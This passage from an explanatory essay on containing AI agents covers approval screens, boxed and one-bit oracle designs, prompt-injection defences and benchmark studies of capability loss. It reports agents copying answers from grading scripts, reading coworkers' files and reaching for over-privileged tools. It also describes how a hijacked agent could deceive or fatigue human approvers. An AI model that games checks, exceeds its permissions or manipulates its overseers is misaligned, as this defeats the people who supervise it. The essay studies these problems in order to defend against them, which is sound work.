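3. Write rules for what becomes possible when several things are available together. Here, a forged application and permission to add suppliers put a fraudster on the list. A listed fraudster and permission to enter invoices produce an approved invoice. That invoice and permission to pay produce the forbidden result.
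4. Start with the permissions and whatever an outsider can supply, such as the forged application. Add everything the rules allow, and repeat until nothing new appears.
5. If the forbidden result appears, break the cheapest link. The company could have a clerk approve new suppliers, or accept invoices only when they match an earlier purchase order.
6. Look for agents that can influence their own approvals. Parisel calls this "decision manipulation". It would occur if the second agent wrote the evidence that another agent used to approve its invoices.
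7. Repeat the calculation whenever anyone adds a permission, an agent or a new connection between systems.

A computer can do the fourth step quickly even for long lists, but it can't find a rule that nobody wrote down. If the reviewers forget that listed suppliers can send invoices, all three agents will pass the check.

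## People who read, approve or act on the agent's output

The company can restrict a program that reads the agent's notes as tightly as the agent itself, but it can't restrict the clerk that way. Suppose the agent's only remaining action is show(text), which puts a report on the clerk's screen. After reading it, the clerk can phone the bank, change a supplier's details or forward the report to a colleague, who can also act on it. The agent's environment includes everything these people can affect, so a proof about outcomes has to cover about as much of the world as it did when the agent had a browser.

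### Why a sound model of a reader is so loose

Nobody can prove that the clerk would never take a particular action, whatever text they read, so a sound environment model still has to allow for the clerk doing anything, including wiring the money to a thief.

In this model, the clerk could wire the money to a thief even without an agent, so the proof fails for every agent, honest or hijacked, and even for a blank screen. The company wants to know whether the agent's text makes the theft more likely. Noninterference compares what happens with and without the agent's actions, but it would rule out every useful report, because the clerk reads reports to act on them.

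A tighter model would have to exclude some responses. Engineers can exclude some temperatures for a tank because physics limits how fast it heats up, but no comparable law limits what a paragraph can persuade someone to do. The company could show its clerks a thousand reports and record their reactions, but the results would apply only to similar reports, and an attacker would write one unlike them.

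Large groups are easier to model than individuals. If 10,000 customers each decide independently whether to pay this week, with even odds, the probability that between 4,800 and 5,200 pay is above 99.99%. Ammann accepts models of people where this kind of averaging works. But the averaging depends on the customers deciding independently, and an agent could make their decisions correlated by sending them all the same message.

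She has doubts about chatbots because natural language seems to her too open for anyone to specify safety formally. But the systems she most wants to contain may be able to model and exploit human psychology, which could make them unsafe to talk to. She proposes letting people see only results that a verifier has checked. One critic asked what fraction of economically valuable work such systems could still do if people used them only where they could verify that an answer is correct and unique.

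### A sealed room

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes Boxed Myopic AI, a design that removes the AI's reason to influence the outside world while leaving the person who reads its output free to do anything. The design uses reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns to choose actions that earn it a high reward, a number it receives for doing well. A sufficiently capable reinforcement learner might earn more reward by seizing control of whatever issues the reward than by doing its task.

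In one design, the AI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The computer has a formally verified operating system and no outside connection. The AI prints text of limited length on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns a reward of 0.

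The AI chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the episode's rewards are final, so gaining power outside can't increase them.

However, the AI has to learn how its rewards arise, and it may get this wrong. Its reward could be the number the operator types or the number the computer has stored. Both hypotheses fit the evidence equally well until someone alters the computer's memory. If the AI believes the second, it could gain by persuading the operator to start something, after leaving the room, that later changes the stored number.

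Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the AI favour hypotheses that need little memory to compute what happens during an episode. If a hypothesis needs *s* bits, its starting weight includes the factor βˢ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 1/2, ten extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. A hypothesis in which the outside world changes during the episode needs extra memory to track those changes, so this factor lowers its weight. Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the AI eventually settles permanently on hypotheses that give it no reason to influence the outside approaches 1.

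The proof assumes that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses the AI considers, that every accurate but dangerous hypothesis needs more memory than the true one, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. The first assumption makes the design impossible to build as described, because the AI would have to simulate the whole world many times over. The theorem also covers only what happens eventually. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the AI would learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards.

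Their evidence for the memory assumption comes from ten simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole. Successful neural networks for the three simplest tasks had layers of 8 to 24 units, while those for the two most complex had layers of 400 and 1,600. They call this evidence preliminary. It supports the general idea that larger environments take more memory to model, but it doesn't test the specific comparison the theorem relies on.

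Even if every assumption holds, the room removes only an incentive, and the operator still walks out and acts on what the screen showed. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), an earlier version of the work, argued that the AI would keep doing whatever task people wanted "even if it became omniscient". The 2021 paper acknowledges that the AI has an incentive to give a *convincing* answer, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell a correct answer from one that is merely convincing. It also states that a human in the loop "is not a safety measure", since the operator is there to reward work that software can't score.

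Cohen and colleagues don't consider a deceived operator dangerous, because people can discover that an answer was wrong and try again. That is reasonable for a research proposal that others will test, but less so for an action that nobody can undo. They also consider blackmail, in which the AI threatens to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. The AI could cause that damage only through the operator, who can prevent it by doing nothing after leaving the room.

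If the invoice agent worked in such a room and earned its reward when the clerk liked its report, it would have no reason to help a fraudster. But if the clerk preferred confident reports, the agent would gain by describing a doubtful $6,000 invoice as certainly genuine. The clerk might then pay it, and if it was fake, the company would lose the money even though the agent had no aims outside the room.

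The 2021 paper suggests two variants that reward correct answers more directly. In one, two AIs in the same room argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens early. This relies on false arguments being harder to defend than true ones against a capable opponent. In the other, the AI scores well when its text helps the operator predict events that people can later check. Both variants should inform the operator better, but neither limits what the operator does next.

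### An oracle that outputs one bit

Another approach restricts what people can learn from the AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, developed this approach in a dialogue in which Alice proposes ever tighter restrictions and Bob looks for ways around them.

Alice begins with an AI that only answers questions. She puts it in a sealed chamber on the Moon, inside three layers of simulation, with a radio link for its answers. Bob objects that people can't foresee every strategy available to a much more intelligent AI. Alice then limits the answers to a few bits and fixes when they arrive. When she suggests asking which of two policies is better, Bob replies that the AI could choose whichever answer leads to the future it prefers.

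Finally, Alice proposes that people choose a theorem in advance and the AI tries to prove it from the standard axioms of set theory. A simple checker reads the proof, outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 otherwise, and is then destroyed. Nobody sees the proof. Bob agrees that this might work but calls it useless.

If the checker is correct and the axioms are consistent, the AI can't get the checker to output 1 for a theorem that has no proof. It can withhold a proof, so a 0 doesn't show that the theorem is false. People can decide beforehand how to act on a 1 or a 0, which they can't do for a free-text answer.

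Bob objects that the bit would be of little use to him and his colleagues, because they rarely know exactly which theorem they want proved. Most of their work is thinking up theorems. He estimates that the oracle could advance some fields of mathematics by decades but his own, AI safety research, by only weeks. If the AI also suggested the theorems, it would again have a wide choice of what to tell people.

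### Answers that leave no choice

Ammann's proposal allows longer answers. The verifier has to show that an answer is correct and that no other answer would be acceptable. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so by the counting rule for side channels it conveys at most one bit of its own choosing. This rules out hidden messages even in a thousand-page answer. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, she suggests limiting how much information the choice among acceptable answers can carry.

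People can often make an answer unique by adding a tie-breaking rule. For example, the company might ask for the payment schedule that minimises late fees and, if several schedules tie, for the one that comes first in numerical order. The verifier then needs a proof that no schedule costs less and that no earlier one costs the same. Establishing this is usually much harder than checking that a given schedule works. In theory, a verifier can check such claims with a tiny chance of error by asking the AI a series of randomly chosen questions, but answering them might take an impractical amount of computing.

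The bound of one bit also requires a fixed release time, because otherwise the delay could carry information. The bound applies to each question separately, so over 20 questions the AI can choose among about a million patterns of answering and declining. If people pick each question after seeing the previous result, the AI could decline some questions to steer them towards a particular project. Writing all the questions in advance prevents this, but people then can't use one answer to decide what to ask next.

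Asking the AI only questions that have a single correct answer limits how far it can steer people, but not how much harm an answer can do. If somebody asks for the shortest program that breaks into a bank's server, the only correct answer is dangerous.

For the invoice clerk, the method covers some useful questions but not the most important ones. It covers "Which approved invoices are due on Friday?" because that has a unique answer, but ordinary software can already answer it. The method is more useful for planning the payment schedule, since the best schedule may be hard to find. It doesn't cover "Is this supplier honest?" because no one can prove the answer.

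### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

When Bob calls the oracle useless, Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable. Bernhard Riemann made this conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859, and it was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof provides a real case to compare with Alice's oracle and Ammann's uniqueness argument.

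The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the statement and the proof were correct, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. They ran several independent checkers on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't affect the result. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that someone rebuilt the project on an isolated machine with no network and got an identical proof file of more than 61.5 billion bytes.

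The checkers therefore didn't have to trust Claude or understand its reasoning. People still had to confirm that the Lean statement matched the Riemann hypothesis, which was feasible because mathematicians had long agreed on how to state it. Nobody has a comparable formal statement of the claim that a report will not mislead the clerk.

The single bit "proved" is valuable by itself. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, many mathematical results had depended on the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised version being true, and a correct proof immediately confirms them. So "useless" is too strong a word for what Alice's oracle could do for mathematics. Bob had conceded this, but his test was whether the oracle could protect the world from dangerous AI, and the hypothesis has no immediate practical applications.

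The bit would also have left out much of what mathematicians want. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile cited by IBTimes Australia, expects that a proof people *understand* would complete a partial dictionary between different branches of mathematics. A checker that destroyed the proof after reading it would have confirmed the results that depend on it without providing the dictionary.

Alpöge worked with Claude on the proof for about six weeks and directed the search towards certain approaches, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He could do this because he saw what Claude was producing. With Alice's oracle, he would have seen only a 0 until a proof was complete. The case therefore shows that a machine-checked answer can be worth having, but not that an AI behind a one-bit interface would have found this proof.

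The text could also have been written in many other ways. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that a team of mathematicians compressed it to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. If each line of the short version left its writer one yes-or-no choice, such as which of two names to give a variable, the text could carry about 76,000 bits of hidden information, compared with one bit for a unique answer. Someone could apply Ammann's rule by asking for the shortest proof, but would then have to prove that no shorter one exists.

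The checks established that the theorem is true, but they would have accepted any valid proof. Alpöge doesn't yet understand all the arguments, and Techno-Science describes researchers trying to turn the code into explanations that specialists can follow. Those researchers will be reading words and methods that Claude chose freely, and the correctness check doesn't limit how those choices influence them. None of this suggests that Claude hid anything in the proof.

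### What an approver can check

Most companies are more likely to have a person approve their agent's risky actions than to lock their clerk in a room or restrict the agent to one bit. The invoice company, for example, requires a person's approval for payments above $2,000 or beyond the daily cap.

The proof of that cap covered only payments that nobody had approved. A sound model must allow for an approver who approves everything, so with pay(account, amount) the company could still lose the full $400,000. A second cap in software would prevent this, for example $6,000 for each approved payment and $130,000 a month for all of them, which leaves room for the $120,000 of larger invoices in a normal month. This cap holds however badly the approver performs, and a careful approver can reduce the loss further.

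How much an approver can reduce the risk depends on what the approval screen shows. If the agent writes the summary, a hijacked agent can describe a payment to a thief as a routine bill. The payment software should display the payee, account and amount from the same record it will use to send the order. It also has to hold the order until the person answers. Some of the agent frameworks Khan tested failed to do this reliably.

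*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that an attacker may manipulate the information in an approval request. The paper suggests showing where each piece of data came from and whether the system trusts it, using labels that an attacker can't change. In its own design, fixed rules determine when an action needs a person's consent, so a hijacked model can't skip the request.

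Even an accurate screen doesn't show the approver every relevant fact. The table lists what the approver would need to know about one of the larger invoices.

| Question | Best check |
|---|---|
| Does the account match the supplier list? | Software, since a person may miss one changed digit |
| Does the amount match the purchase order? | Software |
| Did the goods arrive in working order? | Whoever took delivery |
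| Did the company need them, and was the price fair? | The department that ordered them |
| Does the supplier still control the account? | Someone who rings the supplier on a number already on file |

A clerk who sees only the invoice can't answer any of the last three questions, so the clerk's approval adds little to what the software has already checked.

Software checks don't entirely replace people. Kolluri and colleagues point out that their rules can remove the need for human approval as a defence against prompt injection, but not as a defence against the model's own mistakes. Even with no attacker involved, an agent may misunderstand a request and order the wrong item, and every rule about trusted data would allow the order.

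### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many actions may stop reading the requests. Kolluri and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue and cite research from 2011 and 2016, which predates language-model agents. They count how often their agents need a person's consent, but they don't measure how well people decide. They assume in their experiments that the person approves every legitimate action and stops every malicious one. Their finding that no attack succeeded on one of their benchmarks depends partly on that assumption.

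Sending every action to a person can make the riskiest ones less safe, because the person has less time to check each one. Suppose the clerk has an hour for approvals on each of the month's 21 working days. With only the 30 larger invoices to approve, the clerk has 42 minutes for each. If the company required approval for all 200, the clerk would have about six minutes for each, which may be enough to compare two numbers but not to find out whether a delivery arrived.

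The company can't detect fatigue from the clerk's ordinary record, because a high approval rate might mean that the agent is reliable or that nobody is checking. If one invoice in 200 is fraudulent, a clerk who approves everything without looking is right 99.5% of the time.

A better test is to plant false invoices among the real ones, with the payment step disabled, and count how many the clerk stops. If the clerk stops all 30 of 30 planted invoices, the upper limit on the clerk's miss rate is still about 9.5%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a fraudster who sent five false invoices would have about a 39% chance of getting at least one through, if the clerk's mistakes were independent. The planted invoices need to resemble real fraud. They also need to be rare, because a clerk who expects them may look harder than usual.

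A hijacked agent can also create fatigue deliberately. It could send 50 harmless requests before the harmful one, or resubmit a rejected payment until the clerk gives in. A daily limit on approval requests prevents the first tactic. For the second, the software can block repeat requests about a rejected invoice unless the invoice's record has changed.

### Approving data or approving actions

One way to reduce the number of requests is to ask about the source of the instructions instead of each action that follows from them. Kolluri and colleagues built this choice into an agent called Prudentia. Like the dual LLM pattern, it hides untrusted text from the planning model. If that model needs to read some of the text, it can do so in two ways:

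- **Without endorsement.** The system marks everything the model does from then on as influenced by untrusted text. Every later action that matters needs a person's approval.
- **With endorsement.** A person looks at the text first and accepts it as trusted. The model can then read it and act without further approvals.

In one example, an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring an action that matters. Approving every action takes ten decisions, but endorsing the email takes only one. If the agent only has to summarise the email, endorsing it would add an unnecessary decision, because the agent can read the text without endorsement. On tasks that required reading untrusted data, Prudentia cut the number of requests by a factor of up to 2.5 compared with an earlier agent that lacked this choice.

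However, an endorsement covers the entire text, including anything the person didn't notice. A clerk who opens the PDF can't see the fraudster's white text, but the model reads it. If the clerk endorses that PDF, the hidden instructions count as trusted, and the agent may carry them out without asking anyone. If the clerk had to approve each action instead, they would at least see a payment to an unfamiliar account.

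People should therefore endorse a few typed values, such as the order number and amount returned by a quarantined model, instead of a raw document. The clerk can see both values in full, and the agent receives nothing else.

Kolluri and colleagues deliberately offer no equivalent shortcut for releasing private data. Their agent asks about each action, because whether it should disclose data depends on who will receive it and why. For instance, the company may be happy for its auditor to see a supplier's bank details without wanting the agent to send them to anyone who asks.

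### The 30 larger invoices

The table compares ways of approving the larger invoices, assuming the software blocks any single payment above $6,000 and sets no monthly cap. In the last row, the agent can pay any account.

| What a person approves | Decisions a month | Most that one wrong decision can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each payment | 30 | $6,000 |
| One statement per supplier, with three invoices on each | 10 | $18,000 |
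| One list of all 30 invoices | 1 | $180,000 |
| Each raw PDF, after which the agent may act freely | 30 | $400,000, in several payments |

A total of $180,000 is at risk in each of the first three rows. Grouping the invoices means that fewer mistakes are enough to lose the money. It also saves little work for a careful reviewer, because someone still has to find out whether each delivery arrived. Grouping can save more work when one email contains ten tasks, because one judgement about the sender may settle all ten. The last row is the worst choice because it requires as many decisions as the first and the possible loss is far greater.

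The company can save more work by collecting the approvals earlier, from people who know the facts. A manager approves each purchase order, including the maximum price, before it goes to the supplier. Whoever takes delivery records what arrived. When the invoice comes in, software compares it with both records and pays it if all three agree. Accountants call this a three-way match. If 24 of the 30 invoices match, the clerk has to examine only six.

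The manager and the person who takes delivery approve data, but each decision covers a single order and a limited amount. The company should set a separate monthly cap on these payments and prevent any employee from both approving an order and confirming its delivery.

Each change to bank details still needs a separate decision. The clerk should ring the supplier every time, because one wrong account number would misdirect all later payments meant for that supplier, including those that pass the three-way match.

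## Measuring the capability lost and choosing how narrow to go

The three-way match cut the clerk's approvals from 30 to six without reducing what the agent could do. Most restrictions, however, prevent some useful work. An agent without a browser can't look at a supplier's website, and an agent with a $2,000 limit can't pay a $4,000 invoice without help. To decide which restrictions are worth having, a company needs to know how much useful work each one prevents and how much unnecessary power it still leaves the agent.

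### Four measures

Task completion is the share of a fixed set of tasks that an agent finishes correctly. It doesn't measure how much help the agent had, so Kolluri and colleagues also count approvals. Completion with at most *k* approvals is the share of tasks the agent finishes when a person approves no more than *k* of its actions per task. Approval load is the total number of approvals the finished tasks required.

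If there are *n* tasks and task *i* needs *vᵢ* approvals, then

C(*k*) = (number of tasks finished with *vᵢ* ≤ *k*) / *n*.

C(0) is what the agent achieves alone. C(∞), with no limit on approvals, is the ordinary completion rate.

Suppose each of the month's 200 invoices is one task and the agent makes no mistakes. With the $2,000 limit, it pays 170 of them alone, so C(0) is 85%. The other 30 need one approval each, so C(1) is 100% and the approval load is 30. Weighted by value, C(0) is only about 50%, because the smaller invoices account for $119,000 of the $239,000. The choice of tasks matters as much as the formula, so the tasks should come from work the agent will really do. For example, someone who never used deep research loses nothing when Lockdown Mode turns it off.

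Approval load leaves out failed tasks. Kolluri and colleagues found that in most failed runs the agent kept retrying actions that the rules blocked, and they assume that a person would have noticed and stopped it. That is reasonable, but an agent that finishes nothing then has an approval load of zero, so the load is meaningful only alongside the completion rate.

The remaining measure, excess privilege left open, is how much the restriction still lets the agent do that its tasks don't need. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this over-privilege leakage in *Ajar*. For each task, a tester lists calls that the task doesn't need, weights each by the harm it could do, and checks whether the restriction would allow it. The measure is the total weight of the allowed calls divided by the total weight of all the listed calls. A harmless look-up has weight 1, and an irreversible action that involves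 money or another person has weight 27, with two grades in between.

For example, suppose the invoice agent has to pay invoice 117, which is for $700. The tester offers four unnecessary calls: looking up an unrelated invoice, paying invoice 117 a second time, paying $7,000 instead of $700, and paying $700 to a stranger. The look-up has a weight of 1 and each payment has a weight of 27, for a total of 82. If the agent has pay(account, amount) with a list of approved suppliers and no other limit, the software blocks only the payment to the stranger, so 55/82, or 67%, of the excess privilege remains. With pay(invoice_id), only the look-up is still possible, which is about 1%. The agent completes the task with either tool, so completion rates wouldn't show the difference.

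A restriction that blocks everything eliminates excess privilege but prevents the agent from doing its task. Sharma and colleagues therefore also report sufficiency, the share of the calls needed for a task that the restriction allows.

### Comparing agents that get the same help

Earlier studies of agents with fixed security rules reported losses of up to 30% in task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks in banking, messaging, travel and email. Kolluri and colleagues attribute these losses to an uneven comparison. The agents with rules had to finish every task without approvals, while the unprotected agent could take any action, as if a person had approved everything. In the notation above, the studies compared the restricted agents' C(0) with the unprotected agent's C(∞).

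Kolluri and colleagues instead ran four agents on the same tasks, five times each, and counted every action that would have needed approval:

- The basic agent asks before every action that matters, such as sending an email or a payment.
- The basic agent with information-flow rules asks only when untrusted data has influenced the action, or when the action would send data to someone who shouldn't see it.
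- FIDES has the same rules but also hides untrusted text from the model that plans.
- Prudentia, described earlier, builds on FIDES. Its model sees the rules and the labels on the data, and it has to write down a plan before it reads anything untrusted.

The table gives the results with o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

| Agent | No approvals | At most one per task | Unlimited approvals | Approval load |
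|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 24.3% | 54.4% | 62.5% | 48.2 |
| Basic with information-flow rules | 35.5% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 60.8% | 64.3% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | 66.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 |

FIDES leads the basic agent by 25.8 points when neither gets any approvals, and by 1.8 points when both get as many as they need. It seems to lose 12.4 points if we compare FIDES without approvals to the basic agent with unlimited approvals. With unlimited approvals, the basic agent completes exactly as many tasks with the rules as without them, because the rules only determine when it has to ask for approval.

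With GPT-5, the gap closes even under the old comparison. Prudentia finished 72.7% of tasks alone, and the basic agent finished 72.3% with unlimited approvals. Prudentia's approval load was 7.3, compared with 52.0 for the basic agent. But the older GPT-4o lost capability under the restrictions. With unlimited approvals, it completed 72.2% of tasks in the basic agent, 61.4% in Prudentia and 56.3% in FIDES. Completing tasks under the restrictions is itself a skill, so a company has to measure the loss again for the model it intends to use.

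A restriction can also help an agent complete more tasks. On WASP, a benchmark in which agents comment on or upvote posts while other posts contain attacks, Prudentia needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent with every model tested. Hostile instructions in the posts often diverted the basic agent from its task, but they never reached Prudentia's planning model. These tasks suit the design unusually well because the agent can do them without reading what the posts say.

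Prudentia also costs more to run. On the banking tasks with GPT-4o, it cost about 3.9 cents per task, compared with 0.4 cents for the basic agent with rules, because it takes more steps and uses longer instructions. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce this cost.

Whether the old comparison misleads depends on what the company would do without the added rules. If it would let an unprotected agent act unsupervised, then C(∞) for that agent is what the company gives up by adding rules, and the reported losses are real. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the company would instead ask a person to approve every consequential action, as coding assistants often do. That is the better assumption for an agent that moves money. They still count every approval as equally good, although people who approve too many requests stop reading them.

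### Typed tools against a shell

Those four agents had the same tools and differed in when they had to ask. Changing the tools can reduce capability much more. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested two models with five interfaces on two benchmarks of office work. TheAgentCompany simulates a software firm, with 174 tasks, four internal services and 17 simulated coworkers. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

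The interfaces were typed tools alone, a shell alone, a shell with the typed tools, a shell with a folder where the agent could keep tools it had written, and programmatic tool calling. In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short program that can only loop over the typed tools and combine their results. The table shows average scores, which include credit for partly finished work.

| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
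|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Programmatic tool calling | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Shell | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| Shell and typed tools | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |
| Shell and self-written tools | 67.1% | 66.4% | 46.9% | 45.9% |

Averaged over both models, agents scored 24.6 points higher with a shell than with typed tools on TheAgentCompany (95% confidence interval 20.6 to 29.0) and 6.2 points higher on APEX-Agents (3.6 to 8.7). The shell was also cheaper. With Opus 4.8, a task on TheAgentCompany cost $0.37 with the shell and $1.20 with typed tools. Adding typed tools to the shell made no detectable difference to the agent's score.

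How much capability an agent loses with a narrow interface depends heavily on the work. The gap in scores was widest in software engineering. In corporate law, agents scored about the same with all five interfaces, probably because the hard part is knowing which rule applies, and a shell doesn't help with that.

Part of the gap may come from the particular typed tools used. TheAgentCompany doesn't include any, so Mak and colleagues wrote 60, which can't reach everything a shell can. Agents with only these tools failed mainly by handing in incomplete work or running into access problems. A company could expect to recover some of the loss by continuing to add tools for the tasks that failed.

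The shell was a hazard as well as an advantage. During development, agents with a shell copied answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts and read the simulated coworkers' files instead of asking the coworkers. They did this without any attacker involved, because the shell let them pursue their goal in ways nobody had listed. Mak and colleagues blocked both shortcuts before the reported runs.

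They recommend a shell where the company can isolate it, and programmatic tool calling where security or compliance rules require a fixed list of tools. The invoice agent falls into the second group because it has to make payments, and a shell that can reach the bank isn't effectively isolated.

Programmatic tool calling is attractive when safety must be proved, because the program can take only the actions that the typed tools already allowed. A proof that covers every sequence of those actions still holds, provided it also covers simultaneous calls, as assumption A2 did for the daily cap. The software that runs the program becomes part of the trusted base. The agents used fewer tokens with programmatic calls than with direct calls. They scored 3.5 points higher on TheAgentCompany, with no detectable difference in scores on APEX-Agents.

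Counting tools doesn't show how narrow an interface is. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) compared the default tools of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with a shell-based set and with a single code-execution tool. The comparison used 93 computing tasks and 100 software repairs, each run three times. For each agent and kind of task, the pass rate with the single tool was within three percentage points of the rate with its cheapest alternative. Costs with the single tool ranged from 25% lower to 14% higher, though the increase wasn't statistically significant.

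The agents kept their pass rates with only one tool because that tool runs any Python program or shell command, so they could still do practically everything they could do before. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent can be cut down to one tool without losing capability. A proof about this tool would also have to cover as much of the world as a proof about the shell.

### Completion and excess privilege

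A company can't tell how safe a restriction is from its completion rate, because losing capability doesn't always make an agent safer. Sharma and colleagues found this by testing five systems that decide whether an agent's calls may run. They generated 10,471 test calls from AgentDojo's 97 tasks, of which 9,039 were unnecessary for the task in question.

One task is to read a landlord's notice and raise the standing order for rent to $1,200. The test calls include changing a different standing order, setting the rent to one cent, and reading an unrelated file. The tester submits these calls to the security system at various points in the task, whether or not any agent would propose them. The result therefore doesn't depend on the model's behavior, whereas in an ordinary test a loose restriction can look safe because the model ignored the attack.

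The table shows the results when Claude Sonnet 5 made the security decisions or wrote the rules behind them. The last two columns show results from an agent doing the tasks with no attack present.

| System | How it decides | Excess privilege open | Needed calls allowed | Completion without it | Completion with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model writes a list of permitted tools and values, and updates it during the task | 10.3% | 90% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
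| AC4A | A model writes an access policy once, before the task | 11.1% | 72% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| CaMeL | Software tracks where each value came from | 9.0% | 70% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Permission Assistant | A model judges each call against the user's request | 8.1% | 96% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | A built-in classifier judges each call | 30.1% | Not measured | 92.4% | 89.0% |

Progent and AC4A leave almost the same amount of excess privilege open, but agents' task completion rate was 37 points higher under Progent. Two points of that gap existed without either system, so AC4A lowered the rate by about 35 points and Progent didn't lower it. AC4A's policy blocked more than a quarter of the calls that the tasks needed, while allowing about as many harmful, unneeded calls as Progent's did.

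The excess-privilege figures are imprecise. When Sharma and colleagues ran AC4A three times on identical input, the result ranged from 9.6% to 13.6%, because a model writes a new policy each time. We therefore can't tell from these data which of the two is tighter. The completion rates come from single runs, but a gap of 36 tasks out of 97 is too large to attribute to chance.

Among the simple reference points that Sharma and colleagues also scored, a list that permits each task's tools by name, with any values, leaves 35.5% of the excess privilege in place. A list that also fixes the values, written from the benchmark's own solutions, leaves 0.2% and still allows 91% of needed calls. Nobody could deploy the second list, because writing it requires knowing the answers in advance. Restricting the tools therefore removes about 65% of the excess, and fixing the values removes almost all the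 rest. The invoice company can fix the values in practice, because pay(invoice_id) takes them from its records.

AgentDojo's checks confirm only 27% of the labels that mark calls as needed or unnecessary, and the rest depend on rules that Sharma and colleagues wrote. The test calls also use only values that already occur in the benchmark, so they wouldn't include an account number invented by an attacker. A low score on this measure is a reason to prefer one restriction to another, but it doesn't prove that the agent can't do a particular thing.

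### Agents that choose stronger tools than they need

Excess privilege would matter less if agents didn't use it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task has three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete it. To change an employee's manager, for instance, the agent can use the normal personnel form or write directly to the database with administrator rights. The ordinary tools return a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection.

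Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks before they had tried all the ordinary ones. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small open model Qwen3-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in five tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Telling an agent which tools are powerful somewhat reduces its premature use of them. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on eight models, with a note on each tool giving its level of access and a cost from 1 to 10. The notes cut Qwen3.5-397B's rate of premature use from 38.4% to 19.1%. Irrelevant notes about response times, in the same format, didn't reduce the rate for any model.

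Most of that improvement was only a delay in using powerful tools. The model tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors, and then used a powerful one, although each ordinary tool would have worked on a second try. The share of tasks it finished without any powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. When the prompt also told it to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level, the share rose to 51.1%. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that such notes complement enforcement but can't replace it.

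These results suggest that a company should assume the agent will eventually use every permission it has, even in routine operation. For example, if pay(account, amount) stays available as a fallback for pay(invoice_id), the agent may well use it the first time the records database times out.

### How much valuable work fits

Measuring the loss for one agent would not show how much of the economy could run on interfaces this narrow. One critic asked Ammann what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used powerful AI only where they could verify the answer. Critics also complain that advocates discuss well-understood, closed settings when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but switch to current or near-future general AI when arguing that guarantees are needed.

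Ammann replies that each application can be narrow while the method of producing applications is general. Power grids, supply chains and research processes could each have their own environment model and specification, and together they might cover a great deal. She expects AI to do much of the work of writing these models, so each new application would take less effort than the last.

No study described here measured the fraction, and the benchmarks offer only a hint. In the experiments by Mak and colleagues, agents with typed tools scored about 66% as high as agents with a shell at the simulated software firm, and about 87% as high in the professional tasks. But a typed tool can't necessarily be proved safe. Some of the tools in their set send free-text messages to coworkers or change shared code, and a proof about the consequences would have to model whoever reads the message or runs the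 code. The share of work that fits a provable interface is therefore presumably smaller than the scores suggest. The scores also don't weight tasks by their value.

Narrow applications are also hard to combine, because many jobs need several kinds of action and stay unfinished if one is missing. If a job needs five kinds of action and narrow interfaces have an independent 90% chance of covering each, they have only a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of covering the whole job. Someone could pass the work between several narrow agents, but Spera's result on combined permissions then applies, so it is easier to combine the agents' capabilities than their safety proofs.

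Moon and Varshney's pipeline verified a small agent framework cheaply, which suggests that the cost of each application favours Ammann's position. If verifying larger interfaces costs only a few times more, dozens of separately verified agents would be realistic.

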